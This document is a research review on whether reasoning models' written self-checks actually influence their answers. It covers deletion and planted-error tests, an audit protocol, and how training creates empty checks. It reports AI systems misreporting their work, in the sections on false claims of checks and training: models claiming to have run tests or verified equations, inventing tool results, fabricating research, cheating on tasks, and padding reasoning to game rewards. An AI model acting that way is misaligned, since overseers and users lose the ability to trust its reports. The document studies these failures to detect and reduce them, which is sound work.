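Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show why testing whether a model uses a written step requires changing that step. They trained small models on arithmetic that wraps around after 96, with chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model can compute the answer from the middle expression or directly from the first one, and the text looks the same either way. If a tester changes 18 to 30, a model that uses the middle expression will answer 11, while one that uses only the first expression will still answer 96.

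Self-checks complicate this test because they often repeat work that already supports the answer. Suppose a model reaches 47 and confirms it by a second method. Altering the second calculation may change nothing, because the first still gives 47. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered. Each test measures how much altering the step changes the probability of the model's original answer. The paper's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes, regardless of direction.

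Here are invented probabilities for two checks:

| Earlier steps | Check | Probability of 47, useful check | Probability of 47, performative check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The useful check scores (0.04 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.40, and the performative one scores 0. With the earlier steps intact, altering the useful check changes the probability by only 0.04, so a test limited to that case would detect little of its effect.

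Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and score how much it affects the model's answer. They change the sentence's numbers by up to 3, or delete the sentence if it has none, and make the model answer immediately afterward. On AIME problems, the average score for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was about 0.03, and only 2.3 percent of steps scored above 0.7. About 12 percent of this model's self-check steps scored below 0.005, compared with about 21 percent for Nemotron-1.5B.

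In one example, the model calculates the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, then repeats the last step with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. In a trace from the larger Nemotron3-Nano, altering a verification step changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

The researchers also tried to make a model use checks that it had ignored. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations for the ignored checks. At the best layer, this restored the right answer in 52 percent of cases. They interpret this as making the model truly think through the check. But the added activations also increased the model's attention to the text, which often already contained the right answer, so the model may have copied that answer.

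### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Reasoning Theater* suggests that most reconsiderations reflect real uncertainty, while *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* finds self-checks that do almost nothing. The studies measured different things:

| | Boppana and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Reconsiderations in confident and less confident traces | Forced answers with a step intact and altered |
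| Level of analysis | Whole traces | Single sentences |
| Models behind the self-check figures | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Distilled Qwen 7B and Nemotron 1.5B |
| Questions | Multiple choice, mostly recall | Mathematics with open answers |

Both findings can be true. An uncertain model may write five sentences of checking, of which one changes its answer and four add nothing. Even in the less faithful of the two small models, 79 percent of self-check steps scored at least 0.005, but that is a very low bar, an average change in probability of half a percentage point.

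The method probably accounts for much of the difference. Forcing the model to answer right after a sentence misses any effect that the sentence has on later text. "Wait, let me check that" contains no result, so deleting it may hardly change an immediate answer, but it can determine whether the model goes on to find a mistake. Scoring sentences this way can therefore understate the value of a check, while comparing whole traces can overstate it, because the model's uncertainty can be real even if the written check resolved nothing.

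The studies disagree more directly about difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern of low scores on the AIME and on easier mathematics, whereas R1's reasoning was much less performative on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU. The type of question may matter more than its difficulty in these results, because MMLU mostly tests recall while all three mathematics sets require calculation. Running both tests on the same traces would also show how much the results depend on model size.

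### Planting an error

Testers can plant an error in a model's reasoning to see whether the model recovers. They change a correct trace, remove everything after the change, and let the model continue. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes an early version that changes a single number, usually by no more than 3. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compares the model's accuracy after an insertion with its accuracy when nothing has been inserted, because some attempts fail even without an insertion.

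Silver and colleagues found that recovery from the planted errors described earlier depended heavily on the model and the problems. On GSM8K, the six models other than DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of 61.6 points. R1 lost only about two points on MATH-500, but fell from 98.4 to 80.0 percent on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of new versions of GSM8K problems. Some models corrected the mistake explicitly, while others continued with the right value. Both count as recovery when measured by final accuracy, but only an explicit correction is a written self-check.

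von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models with seven kinds of change, including wrong steps, false facts, unrelated text and harmless rewording. They made the changes at five points in each trace and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five were right.

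Most models recovered almost every time. When changes were made 30 percent of the way through a trace, QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3 percent of problems and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 65.3 percent. QwQ-32B also reached 97.1 percent when it continued the smaller model's traces, so recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace.

These rates are higher than Silver and colleagues found for most models, partly because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved. Some of the planted errors may also have been correct steps. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The step planted as an error correctly states that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original.

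Expressions of doubt became more common right after most changes to a trace, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Rewording it in a more assertive style reduced doubt and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. This suggests that doubt helps, but the rewording also changed other features of the text.

Adding the word "Wait" after each change tests this more directly. On logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 points when unrelated reasoning appeared early in the trace. It raised robustness by about one point or less after a wrong step or a false fact, but there was little room for improvement in those cases.

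Recovery usually made traces longer. After a wrong step, Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about 390 percent more text than in its original trace. In the control, where the step was meant to be correct, it wrote 404 percent more, so the extra text wasn't a response to the error.

If a model's answer stays the same after an error is planted in its reasoning, the model may have ignored the altered step, which makes its written reasoning unfaithful, or it may have noticed and corrected the error, which means the self-check worked. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can force an answer immediately after the error and then let the model continue. If the forced answer is wrong and the final one is right, the correction happened in the later reasoning.

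A passage can also look like a correction while introducing an error. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes adding a concept to a model's activations while it works on a request. In one case, the user had asked for a haiku about blockchain, but the inserted concept led the model to produce one about mitochondria. Before the haiku, the model wrote "Wait, something is off" and claimed that the user had asked about mitochondria.

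### A protocol for auditing one model

Reading traces is a useful start but can't replace these tests. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which the text omits or misrepresents what caused the model's behavior. Human reviewers and model-based monitors often did no better than chance, although the benchmark was deliberately built around cases where reading fails.

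The following audit combines the tests:

1. **Sample traces.** Choose problems of varied difficulty, including many that the model solves only some of the time. Sample several traces per problem and keep the wrong ones.
2. **Mark the checks.** Have a second model mark each self-check and the answers before and after it, then review a sample by hand. Test this labeler on traces with known faults. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) alters the reasoning and the final answer separately, which reveals whether a judge examines the steps or only the answer.
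3. **Force answers.** Record the answer and its probability just before and just after each check.
4. **Delete the check.** Sample continuations with and without it. As a control, delete an ordinary passage of similar length. Record whether the model writes a replacement check, since that can hide the effect.
5. **Plant an error.** Put an error into the step that the check examines, preferably one from the model's own wrong traces, and confirm that it really is wrong. First keep the original check and see whether the model follows it. Then remove the check and see whether the model writes one that catches the error. Include unaltered steps to measure false alarms.
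6. **Use a probe if the activations are available.** Train it on separate problems and compare it with a classifier that sees only the question. The difference shows how much the probe detects beyond the difficulty of the problem.

Results are best reported separately for easy and hard problems. If each condition uses one continuation from each of 100 problems and accuracy is near 50 percent, a difference in accuracy of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

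The combination of results is more informative than any single test:

| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The answer improves after the check, and deleting the check removes the improvement | The check corrected a mistake |
| The answer stays the same, but the check catches planted errors | The check is useful confirmation |
| The answer stays the same, deletion has no effect, and planted errors pass | The check is probably performative |
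| The probe switches to the new answer before the check begins | The check may report a change that has already happened |

To delete a check or plant an error, the tester must edit the model's reasoning and have the model continue from the edited text. As Silver and colleagues note, many leading closed models don't allow this, so outside auditors can run the full protocol only on open models or with the developer's help.

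## How training produces empty or false self-checks, and what reduces them

Supervised fine-tuning, the outcome reward and any extra rewards for style or verdicts can each contribute to empty checks, and the evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. An audit that finds empty checks doesn't show which stage of training caused them.

### Copying the words without the doubt

When a teacher model writes "wait", something in its computation made that word likely, perhaps low confidence in the last step. The student model trains only on the teacher's text. It can learn which phrases usually come before "wait" and write the word after them even when its confidence in the step is high.

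Self-checking words such as "wait" come mostly from training data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" through 120 models and checkpoints. Thirteen of 14 models adopted the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, though none of their base models used it. The other model often began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Reinforcement learning alone introduced "wait" in only one of 18 runs from base models that didn't use it, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points.

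It is harder to prove that student models copy words such as "Wait" without learning to reconsider their reasoning. The best evidence is the model that Li and colleagues trained on shuffled reasoning steps, which began nearly every response with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider.

Some training data encourages false self-checks. *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) describes examples for questions about images in which a language model rewrites a teacher's "Your answer is incorrect" as "Upon closer inspection, I realize my previous answer was incorrect", even though the teacher found the error. A student model trained on these examples could learn to announce errors without learning to find them, so the method also ties each reflection to a marked part of the image.

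Imitation can also teach a model to write a step that it hardly uses to get the answer. In their arithmetic experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the middle step of some training examples with a random number and left the answer unchanged. When only a few examples were altered, the models computed their answers from the middle step. Above a certain rate, the models still wrote the step, but changing it hardly affected the answer, because the original problem had become a more reliable predictor of the answer than the step.

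Filtering SFT traces by their final answers produces somewhat similar data, since it keeps traces in which a faulty check comes before a right answer. It is unknown whether there are enough such traces to have the same effect on a large model.

### Crediting idle checks for right answers

Under an outcome reward, every token in a trace gets the same credit, whether it belongs to "a pivotal deduction or a stylistic filler" (*Self-Distilled RLVR*, 2026). Suppose a model is asked to count the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. If it works out the answer and then writes "Let me double-check. Yes, 47," that idle check gets the same credit as the steps that produced the answer.

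| Final answer | Idle check | Number of traces | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (right) | Yes | 3 | +1 |
| 47 (right) | No | 1 | +1 |
| 53 (wrong) | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| 53 (wrong) | No | 3 | −1 |

The four idle checks receive a total of 3 − 1 = +2, so training makes them more likely, even though deleting them would not change any answer. Wei and colleagues found this kind of imbalance early in training.

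The arithmetic is certain, but its effect depends on the training recipe. In one public training run of OLMo-3, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the frequency of the word "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the frequency fell slightly.

They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait", then applied GRPO. The rate of "Wait" fell from 7.52 per 1,000 tokens to zero, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, which would favor shorter text, but "Wait" also disappeared in a control run with a higher limit. Outcome rewards can therefore remove empty self-checks as well as make them more common.

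Not all the extra "waits" in OLMo-3 were empty. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors and counted how often the word appeared within two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1 to 73.7 percent after an error, and from 19.9 to 25.4 percent after a correct step. The model caught more errors, but a "wait" became only slightly better evidence of one. If one step in 20 were wrong, about 13 percent of these "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11 percent before training.

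### Rewarding the appearance of checking

Developers sometimes reward reflective words directly. *REA-RL* (2025) trains models to reason more briefly, but its length reward could favor short responses with no reflection. It therefore adds a reward based on the density of four words: "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". This reward counts the words whether they are part of a check or just filler.

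*REA-RL* limits the damage in two ways. It counts a cluster of words like "wait" as one, and it penalizes a response only if its density of these words is in the lowest 20 percent of the training data. Above that level, another "wait" doesn't increase the reward. Judging from the reward's design, a model below that level could still avoid the penalty by adding empty phrases. The evidence against rewarding length is more direct. He and colleagues found that rewarding longer responses eventually made them repetitive.

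As a model's answers improve, "correct" becomes the safe verdict when it checks them. The free-riding that Pan and colleagues observed is direct evidence that rewarding checks can encourage models to default to that verdict. This habit can also occur without a reward for checking. In the RISE experiments by Liu and colleagues, models trained only to solve problems judged their answers about as accurately as if they had marked every one correct.

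### Claims of checks that never happened

An empty check at least appears in the trace, but a model can also report an action it never took, such as running tests or consulting a source. If the grader sees only the final response, "I ran the tests and they pass" may receive a higher reward than an honest admission that the model could not run them.

Halstead and Westover suggest that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, may make false claims because of how it was trained. In their example, the prompt requires the model to find the result of some code by carrying out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that requests beyond a model's abilities often lead to deception that is visible in its chain of thought. They hypothesize that OpenAI's training on written rules used a judge that couldn't see the reasoning, so it gave the best grade to a response that claimed to have followed the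 procedure. They also offer other explanations and propose experiments to distinguish them.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for a related test, in which requests depend on a capability the model doesn't have. Earlier models often invented tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had responded.

| Model | Avoided inventing something | Invented something |
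|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 15.2% |

Mythos Preview usually said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. The test uses situations that encourage models to make things up, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. They show that the problem can get worse from one version to the next, as it did between the two Opus models, and can also shrink a great deal.

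False claims also occur when a model has real work to do. The news site Forkast describes a case from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in which the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified", although the model hadn't done the work. Research & Development World quotes the same card as saying that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. The publication also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, detected so much cheating that it couldn't produce a capability score for Sol. Cheating includes more than false claims of checking, so METR's finding doesn't show how often such claims occur.

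### How displayed checks affect trust

A false or empty check does the most harm when it persuades someone to accept a wrong answer. Most experiments with people vary the whole explanation rather than the self-check alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about self-checks.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging the answers accurately. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and recall in the paper.

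| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that traces increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is right, but in its data they raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. The group given arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the drop from 53 to 47 percent could be due to chance.

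*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a clearer mismatch between trust and performance among 559 people solving logic problems with AI help. Summaries of the model's reasoning raised trust but didn't improve performance. People who saw full traces did worse than those who saw only answers, though the traces came from a different model. All three groups overestimated how well they had done.

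*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise found that people relied more on a language model's answers when given its explanations than when given only the source document, and that this led them to miss errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six reasoning formats with 50 participants. People preferred reasoning organized into plans or subproblems, but they found errors more easily in a plain chain of thought. The preferred formats could produce high trust and little willingness to verify.

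Readers are less likely to notice a missing step than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people explanations of moral judgments about images, some with planted faults. Participants reported an error in 69.0 percent of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but in 39.4 percent of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound explanations. A confident tone made them less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. A skipped check is also an omission, so confident wording could make it even harder to notice.

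Two studies examine features that are closer to displayed checks. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), features for viewing sources, double-checking and comparing results raised participants' trust in the output. One participant felt that the tool seemed to acknowledge it could be wrong. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that citations raised trust even when they were random. Both results suggest that signs of checking can increase trust, but neither study compares the same answer with and without a statement that the model checked it.

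AI overseers can react in the opposite way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the criterion that a wrong recommendation violated.

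The overseers rejected 99.3 percent of wrong recommendations that came with no account and 100 percent of those that came with the most elaborate one. But with these claims, they also rejected more correct recommendations. For the most susceptible model, this false alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 percent, while the two Claude models in the test barely changed. Many false alarms arose because the overseer couldn't identify which restaurant a review described, and labeling the reviews made false alarms less common.

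The overseer in this experiment could always see the review that exposed the error, which limits what the experiment shows. An overseer that can't see the evidence, like most people reading "I ran the tests", has to decide whether to believe the claim.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Rewarding verdicts that agree with known answers** is the most direct remedy for a model that approves every answer. The best evidence is that RISE did clearly better on MATH-500 than giving the same verdict every time would have, though it may not have done so on the AIME. Balancing right and wrong answers in training makes this remedy more effective.

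*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that self-checking improves accuracy even when the checker isn't very good, as long as its error rates stay within certain bounds. But rewarding a model for its verdicts doesn't ensure that the reasons it gives for them are true.

**Grading the content of a check** can help, as when DeepSeekMath-V2's second grader penalized invented flaws, but it also gives the model something new to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points a critique covered, the model wrote too many points and did worse on benchmarks. A reward that also penalized extra points worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for the critiques rose while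 its reward for the outcome fell. The developers then had the grader look for repetition first. More generally, training reasoning text to satisfy a grader can hide faults instead of removing them.

Another option is to vary the credit within a trace. *Self-Distilled RLVR* has the model assess individual tokens using extra information, while the final grade still determines whether the update is positive or negative. In its example of a correct trace, the decisive counting and subtraction steps get more credit than the rest. Idle checks should get little credit, but that depends on how good the token assessments are.

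**Requiring outside evidence** makes a false claim easier to expose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on programming tasks in which the developers tested the submitted code in a separate environment, so that the model couldn't tamper with the results by changing its own environment. They also removed files and project history that could reveal the solution. A judge model then examined the submissions that passed, and those that had passed by cheating earned no reward. These measures protect the grade for the code, but to verify a statement like "I ran the tests", the grader also has to compare it with the log of what the model ran.

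When a model reasons about an image, its steps can be checked against the image. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) use a detector to find steps that misdescribe the image and have the model rewrite only those steps. This method requires no training, and it reduced the share of false descriptions without lowering answer accuracy. The models that judge such steps are imperfect, though, and the best one's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings.

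**Keeping some audits out of the reward** preserves a measure that the model hasn't been trained to satisfy. The Beam developers looked for inconsistent grades on nearly identical code and for suspicious passing solutions, and used what they found to diagnose faulty tasks. Kou and colleagues' planted-error test could also serve as such an audit, because it needs only sampled text and a list of words. None of these studies compares the same audit inside and outside the reward, so the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from what happened when critiques were part of the reward.

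A separate audit can still be wrong. In one judge model's labels of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, the share containing a real revision fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent during reinforcement learning. Human experts' labels showed a rise from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. A second judge model's labels also showed a rise, so developers need some human labels to choose a judge.

The table matches common symptoms with their likely causes. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the test should come before the remedy.

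| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" is about as common after sound steps as after faulty ones | SFT copied the wording | Plant errors and compare the two rates | Choose examples whose checks affect the answer, then practice on the model's own mistakes |
| The model repeats right answers more and more during reinforcement learning | Outcome reward credits idle checks | Stop at the first answer and compare accuracy | Edit out the repeats or give steps separate credit |
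| Reflective words increase but error recall doesn't | Reward for words or length | Retrain briefly without that reward | Remove the reward, or stop paying above a minimum |
| Nearly every verdict is "correct" | Approval has become the safe choice | Measure error recall and the false alarm rate | Reward verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong answers |
| Critiques get longer or repeat themselves | Reward for the content of critiques | Compare the critique score with final accuracy | Count each point once and check that it is real |
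| First answers get worse while final answers improve | Credit for the second attempt reaches the first | Track the accuracy of first answers | Reward each attempt separately |
| The response mentions tests or sources that are missing from the log | The grader sees only the claim | Compare each claim with the log | Grade against the log and reward honest admissions separately |
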